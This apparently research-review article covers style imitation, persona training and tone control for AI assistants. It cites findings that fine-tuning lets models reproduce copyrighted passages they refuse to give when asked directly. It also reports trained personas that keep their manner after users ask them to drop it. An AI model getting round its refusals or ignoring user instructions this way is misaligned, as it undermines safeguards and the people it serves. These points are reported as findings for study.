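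Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyse the reasons readers gave in the same experiment, with a smaller group of general readers. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, which an assistant's default prose tends to have, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and syntax. General readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, so the 51% may partly reflect difficulty in judging style. But they chose the fine-tuned passages 80% of the time, so they could evidently recognise some differences.

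AI-text detection gave results similar to the experts' judgments. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Anand and colleagues found similar rates for post-trained and base models, respectively. Fine-tuning on an author's books therefore removed the detectable assistant style about as thoroughly as using a base model would, whereas prompting with 20 excerpts and a description of the style left it almost intact. However, the prompt asked only for the author's style and didn't tell the models to avoid clichés or other habits of their own. An explicit ban might have removed some of them.

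### Whether the gain came from the weights or the extra text

Fine-tuning changed the models' weights, but it also gave them far more of each author's writing, on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompt, according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon. A human imitator who had read an author's complete works would probably also do better than one who had read 20 excerpts. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of using it to change the weights.

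The extra text may still explain why readers preferred the fine-tuned passages. Their preference was unrelated to the size of the author's output, which ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to more than twenty by Haruki Murakami, but even two books contain many times more text than the prompt did. This result doesn't show what fine-tuning on the same 20 excerpts would achieve. The researchers also trained for one pass on Murakami's books and those of three other writers, and for three passes on everyone else's, which made the amounts of training more similar than the amounts of text.

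The conditions also differed in smaller ways. The prompted passages came from three models, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned passages, and they regenerated passages that copied the author or left out required content. These steps probably helped the quality ratings more than the style ratings.

The fine-tuned condition also rests on only 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human ones. The reported confidence intervals account for differences between readers but not for the possibility that a passage was unusually good or bad. Chance is unlikely to explain the style result, because readers chose the AI passage more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors. For the median author, fine-tuning increased how often readers chose the AI passage by 34 percentage points for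 style and 13 for quality.

Some of the fidelity could come from memorization. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on an author's books can make them reproduce long verbatim passages from books outside the fine-tuning data, even though the models refuse to produce such passages when asked directly. In some experiments, models fine-tuned on Murakami's books were tested on books by other writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for copying and found little overlap between the fine-tuned passages and the originals. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a model could still have recalled a characteristic image or turn of phrase.

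A model trained on an author's books learns the author's subject matter along with the style. In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They first trained a temporary set of extra weights on plain restatements of the author's passages, to find which parts of the model's internal state track content. They then suppressed those parts while training on the original passages. This method imitated style more closely than other methods did, and the model memorised less of the training text.

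*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding the amount of text fixed. In this study, Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote scientific abstracts from an outline and three of the author's earlier abstracts. In one condition, the model only had these examples in its prompt. In another, it received the same examples but also had an adapter, a small set of additional weights, trained on abstracts by 203 authors, with only about four abstracts per author.

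A classifier then predicted the author of each abstract. It was right for 53.2% of the abstracts the authors wrote themselves, 49.8% of those written with the adapter, and 31.0% of those written with no information about the author. The last figure is that high because the topic alone gives clues. The untrained model scored lower with three examples in its prompt than with none. Training therefore made a large difference without hundreds of times more text by each author, although the adapter was also trained on the task itself with hundreds of abstracts. Training also made the writing much less fluent.

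A model may not need new weights to get most of this benefit. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, start, as fine-tuning does, by measuring how badly the model predicts the author's text. If the model gives a 10% probability to the token that the author actually used, the error for that token is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the errors for all the other tokens are negative. Fine-tuning would use these errors to adjust the weights, which would in turn change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The new method estimates that change and adds it directly:

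new scores = old scores + η × (M₁r₁ + M₂r₂ + … + M_S r_S).

Here r₁ to r_S are the errors at each position in the author's text, and η sets the size of the correction. Each M converts an error at one position into a change in the current reply. The researchers estimate each M by running the model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and recording which predictions change together.

They tested the method on writing paper titles, news headlines and tweet paraphrases in the style of particular people. For paper titles with Qwen3-8B, the score for word overlap with the real title was 0.372 with five excerpts in the prompt, 0.461 with fine-tuning and 0.440 with the new method. Averaged over the three tasks, the new method scored slightly higher than fine-tuning. Word overlap depends on content as well as style, so these scores are only indirect evidence about voice. Still, they suggest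 that the important difference may be how the model uses the author's text. In fine-tuning and the new method, the model tries to predict the text and its errors are corrected, whereas with a prompt it only reads the text. Users of a hosted assistant can't apply the new method, because it requires access to the model's internal computation.

### Everyday writers and newer models

Most people who want an assistant to write like them have only a few emails or posts to offer as samples. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Catch Me If You Can?*, using texts by 400 journalists, office workers, bloggers and Reddit users. They gave six models a summary of a text and five random samples of the same person's writing, and asked for a new version of the text in that person's style. One of their measures was a classifier that judges whether two texts have the same author. The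 table shows how often it matched GPT-4o's version to the person's original, and how often GPTZero classified GPT-4o's version as human-written.

| Kind of text | Same author, no samples | Same author, five samples | Judged human, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% | 17% |
| Reddit posts | 57% | 64% | 0.7% |
| Blogs | 8% | 19% | 0.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The news finding is weak evidence of imitation, because the classifier gave nearly the same result when the model had seen none of the journalist's writing. The two texts shared their content and followed the conventions of news reports. The five samples made the largest difference for emails and blogs, but GPTZero still recognised most of the output as AI writing. It mistook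 other models' output for human writing more often, including 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails, though it may simply be better at detecting text from OpenAI's models.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten hardly changed the results. This suggests that Chakrabarty and colleagues would not have closed the gap by adding a few more excerpts to their prompt, although ten short samples are far less text than an author's complete works. Samples on the same topic as the requested text worked worse than random ones. With random samples, another classifier placed the right person among its top five guesses for 69% of emails, compared with 36% when the samples matched the topic. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of a person's range. They did not try fine-tuning, because ordinary users have little text and a separate model for each of them would be expensive.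 Their experiment therefore shows a weakness of prompting but does not show whether training would fix it.

A human evaluation in *HyperStyler* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that newer models are better at imitation than these older ones. Raters judged whether a text or its rewrite was closer to a target author's style. A model trained for style transfer scored 0.61, while GPT-5.4, which presumably worked from a prompt, scored 0.47. On average, GPT-5.4's rewriting didn't bring the text any closer to the author's style. Llama 3.1, an older model, scored 0.59 but preserved the meaning less well.

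The wording and structure of a prompt can matter as much as the choice between prompting and training. In *AuthorMix* (2026), raters judged that trained adapters matched an author's style better than a prompt with a few examples, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings showed no detectable difference between the adapters and STYLL, a more elaborate prompting method. Comparing training with only a simple prompt can therefore make prompting look weaker than it is.

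### Giving a small model a persona

An assistant's persona has to hold up whatever the user asks about, not just for a passage, as an author's voice does. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of creating a persona: a system prompt, activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers as it writes, and the paper's own version of character training. It tested 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all of which were already assistants.

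Each persona began as about ten first-person statements. One for the humorous persona, for example, is about not being afraid to tease people gently. For prompting, the researchers put these statements in the system prompt. For steering, they recorded the model's internal numbers with and without that prompt and used the difference as the pattern to add.

Character training began with direct preference optimization (DPO). A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was the teacher. It answered a wide range of requests in character, with the character statements in its system prompt. The small model, the student, answered the same requests in its usual manner, without that prompt. DPO then treated the teacher's answer as the better one in every pair, with no human or AI judge. The training examples left out the teacher's system prompt, so the student learned to answer in character without being told to.

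This stage trains the student to do by default what the teacher did because of a prompt, so the trained persona can only be as good as the prompted one. The student also learns anything else that distinguishes the teacher's answers from its own. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, is a more capable model, so some of the student's improvement may come from that rather than from the persona.

In the second stage, the student produced its own training text. It wrote 10,000 answers to ten requests for reflection, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then used this text for SFT to fill in details of the character that the original statements didn't mention. For instance, one Llama model with a relaxed persona explained its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

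The researchers measured how far training had moved the defaults by repeatedly letting a model adopt one of two traits without saying which, then having a judge model infer the choice from its answer. Training increased the traits in the persona description and reduced opposing traits that the description never mentioned. After training on the loving persona, the average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

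### Telling the model to drop the persona

The main comparison tested whether a persona persists after an instruction to abandon it. The researchers took 500 ordinary requests and added one of eight instructions, such as "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." They counted a persona as persisting if a classifier could still identify which of the 11 personas had produced the answer.

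Models given a persona in a system prompt often reverted to the usual assistant manner. Steering maintained the persona much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but did poorly in Qwen. Character training maintained it best on average across the three models, and its second stage improved on the first.

Maiya and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training changes a persona more deeply than prompting does. But a prompted model that drops its sarcasm when the user asks for a neutral tone has done what the user wanted. The test measures which method produces a persona that survives a later contrary prompt, and whether this persistence is a strength depends on who wrote the prompt. A company may not want users to talk its assistant out of character, but a user who asks for a neutral tone and still gets sarcasm has the same problem as a developer whose assistant keeps praising questions.

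On this reading, the experiment is some of the most direct evidence that a trained manner can persist despite an instruction to change it. The same persona description was easy to override when it was in the prompt and harder after training. The personas were also new to these models, so the result doesn't depend on guesses about how a company trained its assistant.

The size of the effect is less clear, because the eight instructions don't all ask for the same thing. Four ask for a neutral tone, no conversational style or the style of a standard AI assistant. The other four tell the model to stop role-playing, to answer as it normally would or to respond in whatever way "feels most like you". For a model trained to be sarcastic, sarcasm is arguably its normal manner, so it could comply with these and stay sarcastic. The published results average over all eight, so a plain request for a neutral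 tone may have worked more often than the average suggests.

Another test used the conversation itself to pressure the trained model to drop its persona. The original model, before any character training, answered a user's first request in its ordinary manner, and the trained model then replied to "Tell me more." The classifier's performance on this second reply is measured by an F1 score, which combines how often its guesses are right with what share of each persona's replies it identifies. A perfect score is 1.

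| Model | After DPO only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Models trained with DPO alone copied the ordinary manner of the first reply more often than models also trained on self-generated text, which stayed in character. The test included no prompted or steered models, so it shows that the second training stage helps, but not that training works better than prompting. It also covered only one follow-up, whereas *SEQUOR* measured how compliance declines over 50 turns.

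### Coherence and model size

The researchers also had GLM 4.5 Air choose the more coherent answer in each pair, taking the intended persona into account. The table shows how often it chose the character-trained model's answer, with standard errors.

| Model | Against prompting | Against steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 78.4% ± 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 94.4% ± 2.4 |
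| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5% ± 6.2 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |

Training and prompting nearly tied in Gemma, where the result is only about one standard error above 50%. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerated its personas less than the other two models when prompted, and they think this explains the result. If so, the wide margins for Llama and Qwen may largely reflect overacting by the prompted models. The researchers used only one system prompt template, which encouraged overacting with the statement that the model had "a deep desire" to express its character traits. A calmer prompt might have narrowed the gap.

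Another problem is that the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher whose answers the trained models had learned to prefer, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges could introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend adding human raters. The author-imitation experiment is stronger in this respect because hundreds of people judged the results.

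All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights) and are far smaller than current assistants. A larger model may follow a system prompt more reliably and overact less. However, *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), whose experiments include the larger Qwen3-32B, reports that models respond less to persona prompts after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. An irrelevant persona then lowers their mathematics scores less, but they are also worse at playing a role when the user wants one. Many recent models have had a good deal of this training.

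A persona prompt that works can also make a model worse at following other instructions. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without a persona. The personas led to deeper expert content, but strict instruction-following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. Maiya and colleagues found little change in most of their trained models' knowledge and reasoning scores, but they did not test instruction-following, so a trained persona might reduce it too. A developer who tells an assistant to act as a blunt senior engineer may get less praise and more expert detail, but also more replies that exceed the word limit.

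## What users can do about an assistant's tone

People who use a hosted assistant can't retrain it, but they can change its tone in other ways, from choosing a menu setting to writing a program that checks every reply. Researchers have tested only some of these methods, mostly for their effect on length, word choice or imitation of an author.

### Settings from the company

ChatGPT has had menus for its tone since December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. In one example from OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the reply to a request for interview tips opens with "You've got this" when warmth is turned up, but starts with advice on researching the company and practising answers when warmth is turned down. OpenAI says ChatGPT "will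 try to follow" a setting, but gives no figures on how often it succeeds.

None of the four settings controls length. Choosing less warmth or enthusiasm isn't meant to make replies shorter or less complete, so it won't help someone who finds ChatGPT long-winded. The settings also work alongside the chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories, any of which might call for the opposite tone.

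Claude Code's built-in Concise style does address length. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, Claude then puts the result in the first sentence, leaves out the lead-in and closing recap, and answers simple questions in one to three sentences. It still writes in full when the user asks for an explanation, and when it reports errors, gives security warnings or asks the user to confirm a destructive action. These exceptions may avoid some of the harm that Anthropic's 100-word limit did to code quality. Anthropic says Claude works as thoroughly in this style as in the default one, but reports no comparison of the two.

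### Output styles and repository files

Users can also write their own output style. Claude Code puts it in the system prompt and sends it with every request, so compaction doesn't remove it. Anthropic says output styles carry more weight than CLAUDE.md, and suggests using CLAUDE.md for what Claude should know about a project and an output style for how it responds. This is reasonable advice, but Anthropic hasn't published measurements of how much difference it makes to tone. Geng and colleagues found that older models didn't reliably favour the system prompt over the user's message, which casts some doubt on the claim that output styles carry more weight.

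A custom style can also remove Claude Code's own engineering instructions, including how to limit the scope of changes and verify work, unless the user adds the line "keep-coding-instructions: true". A developer who writes a style only to ban praise and summaries could therefore end up with an assistant that tests its code less. A command-line flag that adds text to the system prompt avoids this problem but applies only to a single run of the program. Anthropic also warns that the more instructions a user adds this way, the less strictly Claude follows them.

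Sometimes a style seems to fail because it never loaded. If a settings file contains "explanatory" instead of "Explanatory", Claude Code uses the default style. In the terminal, it reads style files only at startup, so edits have no effect until a restart. Most subagents, which are separate instances of the model that handle side tasks, have their own system prompts and never receive the style. It makes sense to rule out these causes before rewording a rule.

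Users can also check their instructions for contradictions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company read records of its employees' sessions and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations don't cover tone, but the result suggests that many accumulated rules do nothing useful.

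### Concrete rules instead of adjectives

A concrete rule sets a limit or names what to include, whereas "Be concise" leaves the model to decide how long a concise answer is. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for wording that helps a model meet a word count. A language model changed prompts one idea at a time, an automatic check recorded whether each answer met the target, and the system summarised what had worked. Across this and other tasks, including mathematics and image generation, prompts edited using such summaries succeeded on average 1.86 times as often as prompts edited without them. Wording can therefore matter a good deal, though that average doesn't show how much it matters for word counts alone.

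A rule can also specify what an answer should contain. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, gave 12 models factual questions and annotated 500 of the answers. On average, only about 42% of the text in each answered the question. When they told models to give only the minimal answer, length fell by up to 88%, and the answers' word overlap with reference answers improved. That measure favours short answers when the reference is short, so the improvement doesn't show that users would have preferred the shorter answers.

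The same instruction can affect models very differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), instructions such as "Answer with just the letter and ONE sentence explanation" cut large models' median answer by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78. Small models' answers became only 15% shorter.

Numeric length limits aren't always better, though. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe images under several length instructions and measured how specific each description was to its image. The instruction "Be as concise as possible" made the descriptions shorter and slightly more specific. Descriptions written under a hard limit of 200 characters were less specific than the concise ones. A strict limit may cut useful content along with padding, so a developer who mainly objects to padding could ban the recap and set no length limit.

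Anthropic now recommends general instructions for some purposes. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell Claude to write no comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. For newer models, Anthropic replaced this with an instruction to match the surrounding code's comment density and idiom. The new instruction leaves more to the model's judgement but, unlike a word such as "professional", still gives Claude something specific to compare its work with.

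### Examples of the wanted style

Examples show features of a style that the user may not be able to describe. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer tone and format. Controlled studies are less encouraging about imitating one person's style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six recent models three product reviews by the same person and asked for a new review on a different topic. They chose 100 reviewers whose writing was unusually consistent, which should have made the task easier.

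A model succeeded if its review was as close to the samples, on an authorship measure, as two reviews by the same person usually are. The simple prompt had minimal instructions, while the detailed prompt added guidance about style and an instruction not to copy.

| Model | Success with simple prompt | Success with detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% |
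| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% |

Gemini's lead came at least partly from copying. Its 200 reviews under the simple prompt contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly, compared with 58 exact matches between the reviewers' own two sets of reviews. Under the detailed prompt, which included an instruction not to copy, Gemini's reviews still contained 690 exact matches. Users who supply examples therefore have reason to check whether the model has learned the style or is reusing the sentences.

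Newer models may also stick too closely to examples. Anthropic reports that giving its newest models examples of how to use a tool limits the options they explore. A commenter on *notes on collaborating with claude opus* had the same impression of how Claude Opus 4.7 handles examples in general. Neither offers a controlled test, and Anthropic's remark is about tool use rather than prose. Anthropic usually advises making examples varied enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

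Users who write the opening themselves may get text that seems less like AI, though not more like their own writing. In a follow-up to their study of everyday writers, Wang and colleagues added the first 50 words of the person's original text to the five samples, or the first fifth if that was shorter. GPTZero then judged 22% of the models' continuations of blog posts to be human-written, up from 9%, and 47% of emails, up from 37%. However, the authorship classifiers matched the emails and blog posts to the right person less often.

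A description of a style can work better than a sample of it. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, compiled 1,010 concrete style features, such as "Use short, punchy words", and had models write text with various combinations of them. They then trained a system to infer a prompt from a text's style. For human-written targets, these prompts brought a model's output 26.1% closer in style than putting the target text in the prompt did. They measured closeness using a numerical representation of style, which is also the kind of input the system uses, so the system may have had an advantage. Most users don't have such a system, but they could ask an assistant to list the concrete features of their samples and then use the list as rules. Kim and Jurgens warn that descriptions written this way can miss details or invent them.

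### Bans and positive instructions

Anthropic advises telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of saying "Do not use markdown in your response". The best evidence on why bans fail is in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026). Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and banned that word.

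The model broke the ban more often when it had been more likely to use the word in the first place. If P is the word's probability without the ban, the fitted chance of a violation is

1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P)).

This gives about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used, 17% when P is 0.5 and 45% when P is close to 1. The two models with similar em dash rates in Freeburg's test gave little evidence that stronger defaults are harder to change with instructions. Rana's much larger experiment shows that they are harder to change within one model, although individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

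Banning an unlikely word did not make it less likely on average. For words with a probability below 20%, the ban lowered the probability by 0.02 in the 942 prompts where the model obeyed, but raised it by 0.41 in the 62 where it didn't. Weighted by the number of prompts, these changes roughly cancel out. For words with a probability of at least 80%, the ban lowered the probability by a weighted average of about 0.56. This suggests leaving words the assistant rarely uses out of a ban list, instead of pasting in a long list of "AI words" from the internet.

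Rana's task was harder than most requests about tone because the banned word was the right answer, whereas a model told not to write "Great question" can start with its answer. Rana also didn't test positive wording, and *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), which studied a similar backfire effect, says only that it may prove more robust. Anthropic's advice is therefore plausible but untested in these studies. A plain ban removed em dashes from Claude Opus 4.6's essays, and Anthropic's sample prompt for reducing Markdown combines a request for flowing prose with "DO NOT" and "NEVER".

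Several other common tips also lack a published test. Anthropic recommends giving the reason for a rule, for example that the reply shouldn't contain ellipses because a speech program will read it aloud and can't pronounce them. It also suggests writing the prompt in the format the user wants for the reply, and using ordinary wording instead of "CRITICAL: You MUST". *notes on collaborating with claude opus* describes the same practice of giving reasons and avoiding capitals. These tips take very little effort to try, but they can go out of date. Anthropic warns that its sample prompt against Markdown can remove useful structure from Claude Fable 5.1's replies, because that model already formats less than earlier ones.

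### Reminders in long sessions

An assistant can follow a rule less closely as a long session goes on, so users often repeat the rule. Anthropic suggests adding reminders to the user's messages in very long conversations. An output style doesn't replace these reminders. Claude Code sends it with every request, but as part of the system prompt, so it stays at the start of the input while the conversation after it grows.

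The closest evidence that reminders work is the temporary recovery in *SEQUOR*, but that experiment replaced the instruction instead of repeating it. Anthropic says earlier Claude models sometimes needed instructions repeated and could give more weight to those near the end of the input. It also says it was able to delete repeated instructions about tools for its newest models, but it is unclear whether this applies to tone. A reminder such as "No praise or recap in this reply" takes little effort to write, but the user has to remember to send it or write a script that sends it.

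### Editing the draft

A user can also edit the assistant's draft. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested how well this works with 81 people. Each chose six kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. They wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, they supplied details for a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini, then spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

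The researchers used a model trained to recognise authors by their style to compare the texts. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own unassisted writing by 0.55 standard deviations and away from model-written text by 0.41. The drafts also moved closer to the editor's own style than to other participants' styles, so the edits did more than make the text generally more human.

The edited texts kept much of the model's style. They were still closer to model-written text than to their editors' unassisted writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. They were also closer to other people's edited texts than to their editors' own writing. Participants had removed em dashes and words such as "dive", added contractions, and replaced "cozy" with "comfortable". Some added clichés of their own. Participants largely left the same features unchanged.

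Participants mostly didn't notice this. They rated their edited texts as representing their style just as well as the ones they had written alone, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). The measure may pick up features that people don't regard as part of their style. It may also have underestimated how similar the edited texts were to each person's style, because their unassisted writing came from different tasks. Nobody tested what recipients would think. Participants also used invented details, so they may have edited less carefully than they would for a real wedding. After the study, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way when style matters.

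Asking a model to edit the text is quicker, but its revision may show the same habits, as GPT-5.4's poor result in the *HyperStyler* evaluation suggests. A narrow request, such as "delete the opening compliment and the closing summary", gives the model fewer chances to add new habits than "make this sound human" does, but this advice is also untested.

### Automatic checks

A program can check every reply without losing track of the rule. *BMMS* (2026), a proposal for measuring compliance, reports rules about visible features of the text separately from rules that require a judgement about meaning. The first group includes banned phrases, em dashes, headings and word limits, and the second includes warmth, condescension and whether a compliment is deserved. A program can only partly check some rules, such as a ban on closing summaries. It can find "In summary" but may miss a closing paragraph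 that repeats the answer without such a phrase.

The simplest check is to search the finished reply for an unwanted phrase, then delete the phrase or ask for another reply. Anthropic suggests removing an occasional unwanted opening this way. A request that produces the phrase once will probably produce it again, so a script should limit its retries. If a tenth of replies contained the phrase, two failures in a row would probably be more common than the 1% expected if each retry were independent.

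In Claude Code, users can run checks through hooks, commands that the program triggers at set points in a session. One kind of hook can inspect an action before Claude takes it and block it, so it could stop Claude from saving a document that contains a banned phrase. It wouldn't catch a compliment in the chat, because a chat message isn't that kind of action.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a check that runs while the model is writing. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token and lets the model choose again. It multiplies the probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, so a strength of 0.2 divides it by 100. If a user asks for an essay on tapestries, the probability of "Tapestry" might fall from 0.99 to 0.0099 while the next candidate's is only 0.0005. "Tapestry" is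 then still the most likely choice, and the program lets it through. At full strength, the program blocks the phrase completely.

The method removed every banned phrase from stories by Gemma 3 12B, even with a list of 8,000, and an AI judge rated the writing slightly better than before. It also works on sentence patterns, and eliminated "not X, but Y" from the output of another small model. Banning the first token of each phrase was much worse, because it blocked every other word that begins with the same token. Going back reduced the model's speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. A personal list of twenty should slow the model much less. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it is mainly an option for people who run an open model themselves.

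### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the most expensive option, and it isn't available for many hosted assistants. It can reproduce an author's voice much better than a prompt with 20 excerpts did, but the result depends on the method and the data. Poddar and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small model that writes very long answers, on short human answers, but its answers became about 25% longer relative to the reference answers.

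Paech and colleagues used their automatic check to produce training data. Wherever the check rejected a phrase, they trained the model to prefer several alternatives to the token that had started it. After "Princess", for instance, the model learned to prefer names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" to "Elara", a name that Gemma used about 85,000 times as often as people do. With 8,000 banned phrases, this training removed 83% of them, and the AI judge's writing score barely changed, from 67.8 to 67.5. DPO on the same data removed 81%, but the score fell to 54.6.

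The automatic check removed more of the phrases than either kind of training, but unlike training, it slowed the model down. Paech and colleagues didn't test a model that was only told to avoid the phrases, so their results don't show how much better either method is than an instruction.

### Testing a rule

Users can test whether a rule works for them by comparing replies with and without it. Suppose a developer takes 50 typical requests and runs each twice in new sessions, once with an instruction file that bans "Great question" and once without the file. Everything else stays the same, including the model version. The phrase appears in 20 replies without the file and 5 with it.

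With only 50 replies in each group, the true rates could be somewhat different from 40% and 10%. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. If p is the observed share, n is the number of replies and z is 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The formula gives intervals of about 28% to 54% without the file and 4% to 21% with it. These don't overlap, so the rule almost certainly makes the phrase less common, but it doesn't eliminate it. Even if the phrase had appeared in none of the 50 replies with the file, the upper limit would be about 7%. The formula assumes that the replies are independent. Replies in the same session influence each other, so the intervals would be too narrow for 50 replies from five long sessions.

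The assistant might have replaced the phrase with another that does the same job, as when ChatGPT seemed to use more colons in place of em dashes. To check, the developer can shuffle the 100 replies, hide which group each came from, and have someone mark every opening that praises the user in any words. The results might look like this:

| What the developer counts | Without the file | With the file |
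|---|---|---|
| "Great question" | 20 of 50 (28% to 54%) | 5 of 50 (4% to 21%) |
| Any opening praise | 22 of 50 (31% to 58%) | 18 of 50 (24% to 50%) |

In this case, the rule removed most uses of the phrase but had no clear effect on praise. A program can help find replacements by listing the phrases that became more common with the file. With so few replies, some will do so by chance, so the developer should count any suspected replacements again in a new batch.

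Measuring warmth requires readers from the start. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) scored the empathy of emails on a 1-to-7 scale that described 1 as cold and unconcerned, 4 as neutral or mixed, and 7 as warm and accommodating. A developer could use the same scale and compare the average scores of the two groups. Having two people rate the same replies would show whether they agree on what counts as warm. The paper used a Gemini model as the rater. A model is cheaper than human raters, but a developer who uses one would be wise to compare some of its scores with people's, since AI judges can favour flattery more than people do.

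To check whether compliance declines during a session, the developer can run 50 long sessions with the file and compare the first and twentieth replies. If "Great question" appears in 2 of the first replies and 12 of the twentieth, the intervals are about 1% to 13% and 14% to 37%, which suggests that compliance has fallen. Another 50 sessions without the file would show whether the phrase becomes more common late in a session anyway. The developer could then run 50 more with the file and a reminder just before the twentieth reply to test whether repeating the rule helps.
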